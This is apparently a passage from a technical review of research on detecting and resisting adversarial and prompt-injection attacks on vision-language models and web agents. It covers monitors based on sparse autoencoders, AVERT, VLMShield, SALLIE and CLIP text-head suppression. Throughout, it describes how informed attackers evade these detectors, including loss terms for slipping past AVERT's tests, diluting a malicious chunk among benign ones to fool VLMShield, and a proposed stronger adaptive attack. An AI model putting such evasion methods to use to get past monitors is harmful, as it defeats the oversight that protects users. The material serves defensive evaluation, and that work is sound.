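In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20–30%. When the attacker tried to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text's features nearly doubled. The attacker could manipulate more than 60% of the individual features tested, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. The attacker failed consistently only when trying to activate the features that were initially least active, many of which probably never respond to anything.

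The language model's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise a general property of each text, such as whether a news title was about business. After the attack, the share of texts the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The autoencoder's description of the text had changed greatly, while the model still represented the text's overall subject. Li and colleagues concluded that sparse features may be unsuitable for monitoring models unless researchers find a way to separate the reliable ones from the rest.

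To evade SAEgis, an attacker would need to switch features off. This would be harder than in the text experiment in some respects, because the attacker would also have to keep a second attack working at the same time and suppress hundreds of features at thousands of positions. But an image gives the attacker much finer control than a single token does. An 896-by-896 screenshot has about 2.4 million colour values, and the attacker can adjust each of them slightly.

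Replacing one word with a synonym, a harmless change, also reduced the overlap by about 30%, but it did not switch any of the selected individual features on or off. A detector that tracks a fixed list of features may therefore be more stable under harmless changes than one that compares whole sets of active features.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that attackers can evade many monitors of language models' internal activations, including ones based on sparse autoencoders, though doing so sometimes makes the attack less effective at achieving its goal.

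### Autoencoders as a bottleneck

An autoencoder can also hinder an attack without detecting it. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted one into a middle layer of several language models, so that the later layers received only its reconstruction of that layer's activations. They tested jailbreaks, prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker added an optimised string of 20 tokens to a harmful request.

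The autoencoder weakened attacks built on the original model. On Gemma 2 9B, these attacks succeeded 77.3% of the time without an autoencoder, 0.9% with one at layer 5, and 51.4% with one at layer 35. Sparser autoencoders worked better. At layer 20, the success rate was 0.9% with an average of 11 active features and 21.2% with an average of 310.

In the earliest layers, the autoencoder's reconstruction apparently weakened the model's trained refusals. With the autoencoder at layer 5, the model complied with 12.2% of harmful requests that had no added string.

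Saiyed and colleagues also let the attacker optimise through the autoencoder. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based attack was 19.05%, compared with 55.0% on the unmodified models. The success rate of an attack that searches without gradients fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. They argue that the defence does not work by hiding gradients, because the autoencoder passes them through.

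A gradient can exist and still be a poor guide for an attack, as Tramèr and colleagues found with the defence that applied TopK in every layer. There are signs of the same problem here. Gradients at successive steps became more alike, which Saiyed and colleagues interpret as the attack stagnating, and the average loss on Llama 3.1 8B was 31% higher. The standard attack also stopped after 500 steps, which was too early to produce the strongest attack. When they extended it to 1,500 steps on the same model, the strings optimised through the autoencoder worked on the unmodified model 64% of the time instead of 24%. The drop in the gradient-free attack's success rate suggests that some of the protection is real, but nobody knows how much would remain against an attack designed for this defence.

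The CLIP experiment by Stevinson and colleagues found nearly the opposite: reconstruction barely affected attacks built on the plain encoder. Sparsity may explain part of the difference. Their autoencoders came from the same collection in which Joseph and colleagues counted hundreds of active features per image patch, which gives ample capacity to reproduce an attack. Text and image attacks may also differ in how precisely they depend on the activations.

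One result from the language models supports lists like the one in SAEgis. Strings that Saiyed and colleagues optimised on different models tended to activate the same features. The average overlap between two such strings, measured as the shared features divided by all the features either one activated, was 0.36. The overlap with random text was 0.09. Attacks not designed to evade a detector can therefore have a recognisable signature, even when they come from different models.

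### Changing a reading without changing the answer

An informed attacker needs to change the alarm score without changing the attack's effect on the model. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar separation in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. Some systems estimate how confident a model is in its answer and refer doubtful answers to a person. The researchers altered images by up to 8/255 to change this estimate, and rejected any alteration that changed even one character of the answer.

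The tests covered seven confidence readings on four models and three question sets, 84 combinations in all. The readings included the probability of the answer's tokens and several probes on the model's internal activations. Before the attack, a correct answer typically had a 72% to 83% chance of receiving a higher confidence score than a wrong one. An attacker who knew which answers were correct pushed that chance below 50% in 83 of the 84 combinations, often close to zero. Without that knowledge, an attacker could still push it below 50% for the two readings that allowed a fair test.

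Khanmohammadi and colleagues repeated the attack while also keeping the probabilities of all possible next tokens close to their original values. For one internal probe, an average of 62% of the effect remained, so the attack did not depend entirely on changing those probabilities.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then tried to harden the probes by training them against the attack. On one combination, the most lightly hardened probe scored 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack, where 0.5 is guessing. The most robust probe scored only 0.629 on clean images and 0.385 under attack, still worse than guessing. None of the hardened probes was both useful and robust, because they could only become less sensitive to the attack by ignoring activations that also carried useful information. This result may not apply if developers also retrain the vision encoder, which the study did not test.

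Using a separate model to judge the answers helped only when the attacker had no access to it. The judge's average score was 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 when the attacker targeted only the original model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the judge for scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had full access to the judge's parameters.

The confidence attack preserved the model's own answer to an almost unchanged image, whereas an attacker evading a detector such as SAEgis must preserve an output that the model would not normally give. The attacker therefore has less freedom to change the features. SAEgis also counts features at three layers, while most of the probes here use the language model's activations near the end of the prompt or answer.

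The attack needs the model's parameters and a separate optimisation for every image, and the altered images do not transfer well to other models. Saving the image as a moderately compressed JPEG reduced the range over which the attacker could move the readings by a quarter to two thirds.

The attack had more difficulty preserving long answers. When the model wrote about ninety tokens, only about 3% of the attack's steps left the answer unchanged, and the internal probes stayed above chance on two of the four models. The commands that control an agent are often much shorter, so this difficulty may do little to protect agents.

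## Two defences that report tests against informed attackers

The published tests of SAEgis include only attackers who did not know about it. Two other defences from 2026 were tested against attackers who knew exactly how they worked. The developers of both concluded that an attack that evades their defence is usually too weak to do harm. If they are right, detection could keep working even after attackers learn about it. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026), published in November, makes the stronger case. *VLMSHIELD* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), published in April, describes the other defence, VLMShield.

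AVERT reads and edits the attention layers of the language model, which receive the image after the vision encoder has processed it. It does not monitor the encoder itself.

### How AVERT finds unusual directions

An attention head is a part of a language model's layer that collects information from other tokens. Every token has a value vector, and the head's output at position i is a weighted sum of these vectors:

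z_i = Σ a_im v_m (image tokens) + Σ a_im v_m (text tokens)

Here v_m is the value vector of token m and a_im is the weight the head gives it. Information about the image can reach the text only through the first sum.

Nguyen and colleagues compared attacked images with their clean originals. For each attention head, they averaged the change in the value vectors over all image tokens to get one direction. Removing this direction from the image's value vectors stopped 90% of one kind of attack and 54% of another, while removing a random direction stopped 8%. These attacks may produce a shift shared by all image tokens because such a shift affects the answer whichever part of the image the model attends to.

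A real defender does not have the clean original. AVERT instead compares the image with statistics from 273 clean images:

w = B⁻¹ (μ(x) − μ̄)

μ(x) is the head's average output for the new image and its prompt, μ̄ is the average for clean images, and B records how strong clean outputs usually are in each direction. To use invented numbers, suppose the new average is off by 4 in a direction where B is 8, and by 2 in a direction where B is 0.5. The entries of w are 4/8 = 0.5 and 2/0.5 = 4, so w points mainly along the second direction, where clean images rarely have much activity. Removing w alone stopped 93% and 43% of the same two kinds of attack.

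To catch more of the rest, AVERT looks for directions u in which the image has far more energy than clean images do:

λ(u) = (uᵀ C(x) u) / (uᵀ B u)

C(x) contains the same statistics as B, but computed for the image itself and without B's small constant. AVERT combines w with the directions that have the highest ratios to form what Nguyen and colleagues call the anomalous value subspace. AVERT removes this subspace, which takes up 16 of each head's 128 dimensions on Qwen2-VL, 32 on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5, and 64, or half, on LLaVA.

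Finding the subspace requires no example attacks, so this step is closer to true anomaly detection than the SAEgis feature list is. However, the developers did use example attacks to choose how many directions to remove.

### Testing the answer

The unusual directions also carry legitimate information, such as what the model needs to read text in the image. AVERT therefore first lets the model answer normally and removes the directions only if the answer fails one of two tests.

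One test measures how much less likely the answer becomes when AVERT removes the subspace. If ℓ_t is the log-probability of the answer's t-th token and ℓ_t^⊥ is the same quantity after the removal, the likelihood collapse is

s_LC = average of (ℓ_t − ℓ_t^⊥) over the three tokens that drop most

The other test measures whether the answer ignores the user's question. AVERT replaces the question q with three fixed, unrelated ones, such as "What is the capital of France?", and computes

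s_QI = average of (ℓ_t(q′) − ℓ_t(q)) over the first four tokens and the three questions q′

On Qwen2-VL, AVERT flags an answer if s_LC is at least 3.59 or s_QI is at least −1.98. It then generates a new answer with the subspace removed from the image's values in every layer.

In one example, the user asks the model to classify a street scene, and the attacked image makes it describe two zebras in the woods. The collapse score is 5.91, so the three most affected tokens become roughly 370 times less likely, compared with a threshold of about 36 times. The question score is −1.79, so the first four tokens keep about a sixth of their probability even when the question is about arithmetic or geography. The zebra answer fails both tests, and the repaired answer describes a street.

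### Results against unaware attackers

Nguyen and colleagues tested AVERT on four kinds of perturbation attack. These make the model output a fixed text, serve goals such as hijacking or denial of service, append spam or a malicious link to a real answer, or insert a tool call, such as one that deletes the user's e-mails. The attacker had full access to the model but did not know about the defence.

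*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced GTM, the closest competitor on three of the four models. GTM blanks out the 5% of image tokens that most affect the size of the model's last hidden vector. In the table, "usefulness kept" is the defended model's score on clean inputs as a share of the undefended model's score, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AVERT | Usefulness kept, AVERT | Attack success, GTM | Usefulness kept, GTM |
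|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 0.6% | 98.0% | 1.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.2% | 98.0% | 0.6% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 0.1% | 80.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.3% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 95.4% |

GTM stops nearly as many attacks, so AVERT's main advantage is that it leaves most answers to clean inputs unchanged. The developers tested AVERT on the newer Qwen3-VL against only one of the four kinds of attack, and it reduced that attack's success rate from 95.2% to 1.7%.

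AVERT needs a fairly high false positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues allowed the tests to flag up to 5% of clean answers. When they reduced this to 0.25%, AVERT stopped only 78.6% of the attacks in that experiment. For the earlier 50-screenshot task, a 5% rate gives about a 92% chance of at least one unnecessary repair. A repair does less damage than a blocked task because the agent still receives an answer. They also found that short answers, such as an agent's commands, raise fewer false alarms than long ones. AVERT roughly doubles the time per answer.

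Stopping the attacker's text does not always restore the right answer. On attacked images, the defended models answered the user's question in 59.5% to 70.4% of cases, according to a language model that Nguyen and colleagues used as a judge. One repaired model, when asked about the breed of the dog in a picture of a baseball player, answered that it was a Dachshund, although the picture contained no dog.

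These errors also explain why AVERT's results do not conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which counts any wrong answer as a failure. The attack success rate AVERT reports counts only answers that contain what the attacker wanted, so a defence can reach a very low rate without being close to a robust classifier. The measure suits attacks that need an exact command, but it would miss attacks that only aim to make an agent mistake one product for another.

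### Attacks that know about AVERT

Nguyen and colleagues ran their adaptive tests on only one model, Qwen2-VL. They gave the attacker full knowledge of AVERT and allowed changes of up to 16/255 per colour value.

The removal-aware attack tries to make the attacker's text, or payload, survive the repair. If L is the usual loss for the payload and L_⊥ is the same loss with the subspace removed, the attack minimises

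L₁ = L + L_⊥

The gate-aware attack also tries to pass both tests:

L₂ = L₁ + max(0, s_LC − τ_LC + 0.5) + max(0, s_QI − τ_QI + 0.5)

τ_LC and τ_QI are the two thresholds. Each added term falls to zero once its score is 0.5 below the threshold.

The developers tried both attacks in two settings. In the question-agnostic setting, each of 12 images had to work for many questions, and the developers tested each image on 40 questions that the attacker had not used. In the question-specific setting, the attacker made one image for each of 48 known questions.

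| Attack | Setting | Success with no defence | Success against AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-aware | Question-agnostic | 84.4% | 25.8% |
| Removal-aware | Question-specific | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Gate-aware | Question-agnostic | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gate-aware | Question-specific | 16.7% | 14.6% |

An attacker can choose the better method, so the removal-aware rows are the measure of AVERT's protection in these tests. Removal-aware attacks succeed about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.6% for attackers unaware of the defence. AVERT still stops about 70% of the removal-aware attacks that would otherwise succeed, far better than most of the detectors described so far did against informed attackers. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a payload can survive the repair.

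The gate-aware attack's low success rates are weak evidence that AVERT blocks it, because the attack rarely produced a working image even against the undefended model. In the question-specific setting, eight of 48 images (16.7%) controlled the undefended model and seven (14.6%) controlled the defended one, so AVERT made almost no difference to the attacks that worked.

### Must a working attack betray itself?

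Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off. The payload produces the two signals that AVERT measures, so an attacker who hides them also weakens the payload. This is a more precise version of the assumption that attacks leave traces. AVERT measures whether the answer depends on whatever is unusual, and an attacker cannot make the answer independent of the attack.

The argument has a gap because the answer must depend on the perturbation, but not necessarily through directions that are unusual compared with clean images. The removal-aware attack is designed to make the payload likely even without those directions. If it succeeds, removing them barely changes the payload's probability, so the answer should also pass the collapse test.

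An attacker could in principle avoid the question test too. An image made for one known question needn't produce the same answer to other questions. Even a question-agnostic image only has to work for questions people ask about pictures, and an informed attacker knows which three unrelated questions AVERT uses. The test also covers only the first four tokens, so it should have little effect on a payload that follows a genuine answer. The collapse test would have to catch that payload on its own.

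Some adaptive attacks get past AVERT, so the claim is false in its strict form. Having to evade detection may still make an attack much harder, and research on text gives some independent support for this. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five ways of detecting injected instructions from a language model's internal state. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models and separated the attacks the model obeyed from those it did not.

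A detector that measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction recognised successful attacks better than unsuccessful ones. On a Qwen model, a successful attack had a 94.9% chance of scoring higher than a harmless input, and an unsuccessful one had a 69.1% chance. On a Gemma model, the figures were 88.7% and 63.6%. A probe trained to detect injections showed the opposite pattern, with 63.7% for successful attacks and 89.8% for unsuccessful ones on Qwen. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to where the model forms its response carry more information about whether an attack will succeed.

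This supports AVERT's choice to examine attention and the answer instead of the encoder's features. But the attackers in that study never saw the detectors' scores and did not try to lower them, so the results show only that successful attacks leave a trace when attackers do not try to hide it. Most of the detectors broken since 2017 also caught attacks that were not designed to evade them.

GTM relies on a similar idea, that an attack depends on a few critical image tokens. Its developers left adaptive attackers to future work, but one of their experiments suggests how an attacker might benefit from knowing the defence. When the payload began with the same word as the model's natural answer, 24.55% of attacks succeeded despite GTM, compared with 0.91% when the first words differed.

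### Real weakness or a poor attack

The gate-aware results may mean that evading AVERT weakens an attack, or that this attack failed because Nguyen and colleagues optimised it badly.

Some evidence suggests that having to pass the two tests really does weaken the attack. The gate-aware attack used the same images, questions, payloads and amount of optimisation as the removal-aware attack, but adding terms for the two tests reduced success on the undefended model from 84.4% to zero in one setting and from 75.0% to 16.7% in the other. These terms also switch off once the attack passes the tests, so the attacker does not spend effort lowering the scores further.

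But the attack adds four terms with equal weights, the kind of sum Carlini and Wagner had warned about. Bryniarski and colleagues also found that the gradients for fooling the model and for evading the detector often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the last.

An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on how they handle this conflict. Against the honeypot detector, with image changes limited to 1% and the detector wrongly flagging half of all clean images, attacks that switched between the two goals succeeded 50.5% of the time. Attacks that also removed the part of each step that interfered with the other goal succeeded 93% of the time.

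The attack may also have failed because of how it handled the subspace, which depends on the image but was recomputed only once every 10 updates. Each update can move a colour value by 1/255, so a value can change by up to 10/255 before the attacker recomputes the subspace, out of a total limit of 16/255. The attack also appears to treat the subspace as fixed between recomputations. If so, its gradients contain no information about how to change the image so that AVERT removes the wrong directions.

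A better experiment would start with removal-aware images that already control the undefended model. The attacker would then lower the two test scores while keeping the payload intact, using the switching method of Bryniarski and colleagues. At every step, the attacker would recompute the subspace and pass gradients through that calculation. The researchers would record how often the payload still appears on the undefended model as the scores fall, and repeat the experiment with more steps, several starting points and larger pixel limits.

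The trade-off would be real if the payload still disappeared whenever an image passed both tests, even under generous limits. If many images passed both tests and kept the payload, the apparent trade-off would reflect a weakness in the original attack. This second outcome is quite plausible, because seven images already did both within the existing limit.

The samples are too small to be conclusive. With 7 successes in 48 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 27%. The question-agnostic attack never succeeded in 480 trials, but those trials used only 12 images, so the result is compatible with an attack that works on one image in five. The adaptive payloads, which Nguyen and colleagues took from their development data, imitate only two of the four kinds of attack. They leave out appended links and tool calls, the kinds closest to hijacking an agent.

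### VLMShield

VLMShield is a separate program that examines a prompt before the vision-language model receives it. It looks for requests that would lead to harmful content, including jailbreaks hidden in text or images. It does not specifically target prompt injection, which matters because many injected instructions look harmless. When Nguyen and colleagues tested ECSO, another defence that intervenes only when content seems harmful, injection attacks still succeeded 73% to 90% of the time.

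The detector uses CLIP, which can process only 77 tokens of text at once. VLMShield divides a longer prompt into overlapping chunks of 75 tokens and obtains a vector e_i of 768 numbers for each. It then averages them, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the others:

w_i = average cosine similarity between e_i and the other chunks' vectors

E_text = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i

It joins this vector to CLIP's 768-number summary of the image, and a small three-layer network classifies the combined 1,536 numbers as benign or malicious. Qi and colleagues used 22,000 benign and 22,400 malicious examples to build the classifier, keeping a fifth of them for testing. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, this is a second classifier trained on known attacks.

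When attackers were unaware of VLMShield, it missed at most 0.19% of attacks from the collection used in training and 2.13% from other collections. It wrongly flagged none of the clean prompts from its training sources but 3.67% of those in MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models. One false alarm was a question about a diagram for repairing a punctured tyre.

The perfect score on familiar clean prompts may partly reflect differences between the datasets, because the harmless examples came from image-caption collections and the malicious ones from a jailbreak collection. Qi and colleagues reply that attacks of the same type from different collections cluster together, away from harmless prompts. Their low error rates on other collections also support this.

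### Four ways to evade VLMShield

Qi and colleagues tested four adaptive strategies on Qwen2.5-VL. They optimised extra text at the end of the prompt, optimised changes to the image, combined several changes, or hid one malicious chunk among many harmless ones. Except for the last strategy, the attacker minimised

(1 − λ) · L_adv + λ · L_evade

where L_adv is low when the model produces harmful content and L_evade is low when VLMShield classifies the prompt as benign.

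They separately measured the share of attacks that evaded the detector and the share that still led to output another language model classified as harmful. They multiplied the two shares to estimate how often an attack did both.

| Attack | Evaded VLMShield | Output still harmful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, λ = 0.5 | 2.82% | 50.20% | 1.41% |
| Text, λ = 1 | 4.47% | 18.09% | 0.81% |
| Image, λ = 0.5 | 3.21% | 42.62% | 1.37% |
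| Image, λ = 1 | 5.04% | 13.17% | 0.66% |
| Text and image together, λ = 0.5 | 4.83% | 42.74% | 2.06% |
| Text and image together, λ = 1 | 6.02% | 12.37% | 0.74% |
| Two image methods together, λ = 0.5 | 4.06% | 45.02% | 1.83% |
| Two image methods together, λ = 1 | 5.63% | 14.04% | 0.79% |
| One malicious chunk in 20 | 1.12% | 80.72% | 0.90% |
| One malicious chunk in 100 | 8.73% | 43.80% | 3.82% |

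Qi and colleagues conclude that evading VLMShield necessarily makes an attack less harmful. Measuring harm separately from evasion is good practice, but the rows where λ is 1 cast serious doubt on the attack's optimisation. In those rows the attacker optimises only for looking benign, so a trade-off with harmfulness can't limit the attack, yet it evaded the detector at most 6.02% of the time.

Gradient attacks normally do far better against a small network that reads another network's activations. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues fooled both the classifier and Dense Layer Analysis, which has a similar design, every time. The difference may be partly due to restrictions on the text attack, which could add to the original harmful request but not change it. These restrictions don't easily explain the image results. Qi and colleagues themselves report that some image attacks not aimed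 at VLMShield evaded it with changes below 2/255, which moved CLIP's summary just far enough to avoid detection.

Hiding one chunk among many needs no optimisation and gives the clearest evidence against a necessary trade-off between evasion and harm. As the number of chunks rose from 20 to 100, evasion increased almost eightfold while the harmful share fell by less than half. The product of the two rose from 0.90% to 3.82% and was still rising at the longest prompt tested. A hundred chunks is roughly 6,500 tokens, which an agent's instructions and the text of a web page could easily reach.

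The product may also be inaccurate, because it equals the true joint rate only if the harmful share is measured among prompts that evaded the detector, or if evasion and harm are independent. Qi and colleagues define the harmful share over the attack inputs in general, and argue that evasion and harm are linked. Counting the attacks that achieved both evasion and harm would avoid the problem. They also give no sample sizes for the adaptive tests. In the introduction they report 1.41% as the highest product, but the tables contain 2.06% and 3.82%.

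### Outside tests

AVERT and VLMShield each report only adaptive attacks that their own teams designed, and each tests them on a single model. No outside group seems to have retested either defence. This means little for AVERT, which is only weeks old, but VLMShield has been public since April.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide the closest outside evidence in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, which tested 11 other defences for web agents. They placed ordinary-looking pop-ups on copies of real websites, with buttons that led to the attacker's page or file. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to 10 attempts to revise a pop-up with a language model, without using gradients.

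Two of the defences resemble parts of VLMShield because they classify a vector that summarises the page's image or text. Neither raised any alarms, even on the original pop-ups. SnapGuard, Du and colleagues' screenshot detector, initially reduced the attack success rate to 15.9% for agents that received both screenshots and a list of page elements, and to 24.3% for agents that received only screenshots. After the attacker adapted, the rates rose to 80.6% and 78.3%.

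SnapGuard's initial success was partly accidental. Most of its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and on the first type of agent, the plain borders of the screenshots had triggered that check. Zhang and colleagues excluded pixel-level perturbations, the only attacks AVERT is designed to stop, so their results don't test AVERT's figures for adaptive attacks.

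## Attacks written as readable text

The pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues used contain ordinary words, as do almost all harmless web pages. A feature that responds to writing will therefore be active on both attacked and harmless pages, which makes attacks written as readable text harder to detect by their features than perturbations.

The text is an attack because the agent treats it as an instruction that the user did not give. Whether that is a problem depends on who wrote the text and what the user wanted. A "confirm payment" button belongs on a checkout page, but the same button in an advert could be an attack if the agent is only supposed to compare prices. In models such as Qwen2.5-VL, the vision encoder processes the screenshot without the user's request, so its features cannot show whether the text conflicts with it. The language model receives both and could in principle represent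 the conflict.

Researchers have still learned a good deal about how encoders represent writing. Most of this work is on CLIP, and most of it aims to suppress the text's effect rather than detect the attack.

### The attention heads that carry words

CLIP's vision encoder summarizes an image in an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the image patches through attention heads. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry written words into this summary. They trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, using pictures with a wrong label written on them. Probes for the pictured object improved gradually across layers, while probes for the written word did badly in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and were over 99% accurate at the last layer.

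To find the heads responsible, they added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. If A_t is the attention that the class token pays to patch t, a head's score is in effect

T = average over images of (Σ A_t over text patches / Σ A_t over all patches)

The text covered the bottom two of the 14 rows of patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly would score 2/14, or about 0.14. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

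Hufe and colleagues then worked down the ranking and switched off one head at a time, keeping each change that improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped before accuracy on clean pictures fell by a full percentage point. The smallest of the five CLIP models lost 8 of its 144 heads, and none lost more than about a tenth. Accuracy on attacked pictures from 100 classes rose by 17 to 22 points, for example from 46.9% to 66.8% in the smallest model. On three collections of clean pictures, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.74 points.

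In a side experiment, Hufe and colleagues used a text head as a detector. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model pays more attention to the patches when an image contains writing. When they scored pictures by the strength of this attention, an attacked picture had an 88.7% chance of scoring higher than an unaltered one. The unaltered pictures with high scores contained watermarks and copyright notices, which the head had correctly detected as text but which were harmless.

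They also trained a linear classifier for the same task, and it separated the two sets perfectly. But it had learned the particular look of the added text, so it classified many pictures with real-world writing as free of text. An attacker who used a different style of text might well have gone undetected.

### Finding text features without labels

Joseph and colleagues suppressed text using a sparse autoencoder instead of attention heads. They compared each feature's average strength on clean pictures and on the same pictures with words added, much as SAEgis does for perturbations. They then set 495 of the 49,152 features in CLIP's last layer to zero, including those with a large difference and others that pointed in similar directions. Accuracy on three standard typographic attack datasets rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures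 fell by 0.7 percentage points.

Both methods need pictures with known labels. In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found text heads without them. They trained a separate sparse encoder on the output of every attention head in the last fifth of the network, then looked at which images activated each feature most. For a feature c with N such images, the clarity score is

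CS(c) = average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of all pairs of those images

A feature for Siamese cats selects pictures that resemble each other, so its score is high. A feature for lettering might select a camera lens, a book cover and a street sign, which have little in common except the writing, so its score is low. A head whose features mostly score low is probably a text head. A second score uses gradients to measure how much of a feature's activation comes from patches that contain text. The two scores agreed more closely towards the end of the network.

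After identifying the heads, Liu and colleagues redirected all of the heads' attention away from the image patches. They also tried a gated version that does this only when a head is unusually active. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models, with heads chosen by clarity score.

| Pictures | No defence | Dyslexify | Liu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
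| Clean | 81.5% | 81.3% | 80.5% | 81.4% |
| Mixed attacks (RTA-100) | 55.1% | 66.1% | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| Sticky notes (Disentangling) | 45.6% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| Sticky notes (PAINT) | 55.1% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 68.4% |
| Signs, billboards and similar text added by an image editor | 57.7% | 71.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for one model on the first set of sticky notes. The largest loss on clean pictures was 3.3 points, for the biggest model, and gating reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

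The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues suppressed random sets of the same size, accuracy on attacked pictures changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and accuracy on clean pictures usually fell much more. The exception is the biggest model, where the best of 20 random sets did almost as well as the chosen set.

### Heads that respond to lettering

Liu and colleagues repeated the gradient-based scoring with scrambled letters. The ranking of the heads hardly changed in a small CLIP model (rank correlation 0.98) and stayed similar in a larger one (0.79). The heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms real words. A detector based on their activity could not distinguish an instruction from a price, or a hostile instruction from a harmless one.

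The encoder does hold more than this. Hufe and colleagues' probes identified the written word almost every time, so its identity reaches the final summary. But the probes only had to choose among 100 object names. Recognising that a sentence somewhere on a crowded page is an instruction is much harder, and none of these experiments tested it.

The gated version of the defence comes closest to feature-level anomaly detection. For each text head, it computes φ(x), the size of the head's contribution to the class token, and suppresses the head if

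(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text. This works for photographs, where writing is the exception. To use invented numbers, suppose φ averages 10 on text-free photographs with a standard deviation of 2. A harmless web page might score 20, which is five standard deviations above the average, so the gate would open on nearly every screenshot.

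Recalibrating on harmless web pages would stop these alarms but would hide the attack. Pages differ greatly in how much text they contain, so φ might then average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. One injected sentence that raises φ from 20 to 20.5 would move the score by only an eighth of a standard deviation, so the amount of text on a page is a poor measure of whether some of it is malicious.

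### What suppression does to an agent that must read

A web agent needs to read buttons, prices and form labels. Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability CLIP loses when its text heads are switched off. They tested CLIP on matching a picture of a word to the right word in a short list. Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% in the smallest model and from 74.8% to 54.5% in the largest. Across all models and two list lengths, the drop was between 8 and 30 points. They conclude that the altered models are unsuitable wherever reading is useful.

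That is acceptable in systems that don't need to read text, such as a CLIP-based model Hufe and colleagues also tested, which looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Writing a wrong diagnosis on the photograph cut the model's accuracy by as much as 22 points, and switching off the text heads recovered up to 19.3.

Suppression may also protect an agent less than it protects CLIP. Dyslexify changes only what reaches the class token, but many vision-language models pass the language model the patch vectors, which still contain the written words. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this. Liu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by switching off the whole output of the text heads in three families of vision-language model. On multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text, accuracy rose by only about one point in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, and InternVL3.5 showed no real improvement.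 In one comparison, switching off random heads helped just as much except on the hardest questions. They did not measure how much reading ability the models lost.

Removing the text from the picture worked better than changing the encoder. As a check, Hufe and colleagues used a text-recognition program to find writing and then blurred it. This was 1.7 to 10.8 points more accurate than Dyslexify on attacked pictures across all five CLIP models, and it changed accuracy on clean pictures by at most 0.3 points. But an agent can't read a web page if all its text is blurred. A defence for agents has to remove some text and keep the rest, so it must judge what the text means.

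Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested an informed attacker, and Joseph and colleagues report results on fixed collections of attacks. Hufe and colleagues argue that testing an informed attacker is not feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. That rules out the most direct gradient attack, but an attacker can also vary the wording or appearance of the text and keep whatever works, as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did. Other attackers optimise the rendered text directly. Liu and colleagues do list changes that their heads might not detect, including handwriting, heavy distortion and very low contrast.

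### SALLIE and its stored examples

A detector inside the language model can at least take the user's request into account. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents one that compares each new input with stored examples to look for prompt injections and jailbreaks in both text and images. It needs one pass through the model, before the model writes anything.

SALLIE reads the activation vector at the last position of the input, where the model has already processed the image and the accompanying text. At each layer l it finds the k stored examples with the most similar vectors and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages over a range of layers ℒ:

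p_l(x) = (number of malicious examples among the k nearest) / k

p̄(x) = average of p_l(x) over the layers in ℒ

SALLIE flags the input if p̄(x) reaches a threshold. The stored collection holds about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. The method needs no trained classifier, but, like SAEgis, it depends on attacks its developers already had.

Azov and colleagues tested it on 646 attack images and 460 harmless ones. In the "fully tuned" version, they chose k, the layers and the threshold separately for each model. In the "threshold only" version, they chose only the threshold separately and kept the other settings the same across models.

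| Model | Version | Attacks caught (of 646) | Harmless images flagged (of 460) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Fully tuned | 646 | 49 |
| Phi-3.5 | Threshold only | 630 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | Fully tuned | 457 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | Threshold only | 352 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 | Threshold only | 623 | 3 |
| SmolVLM2 | Fully tuned | 182 | 0 |
| SmolVLM2 | Threshold only | 147 | 1 |

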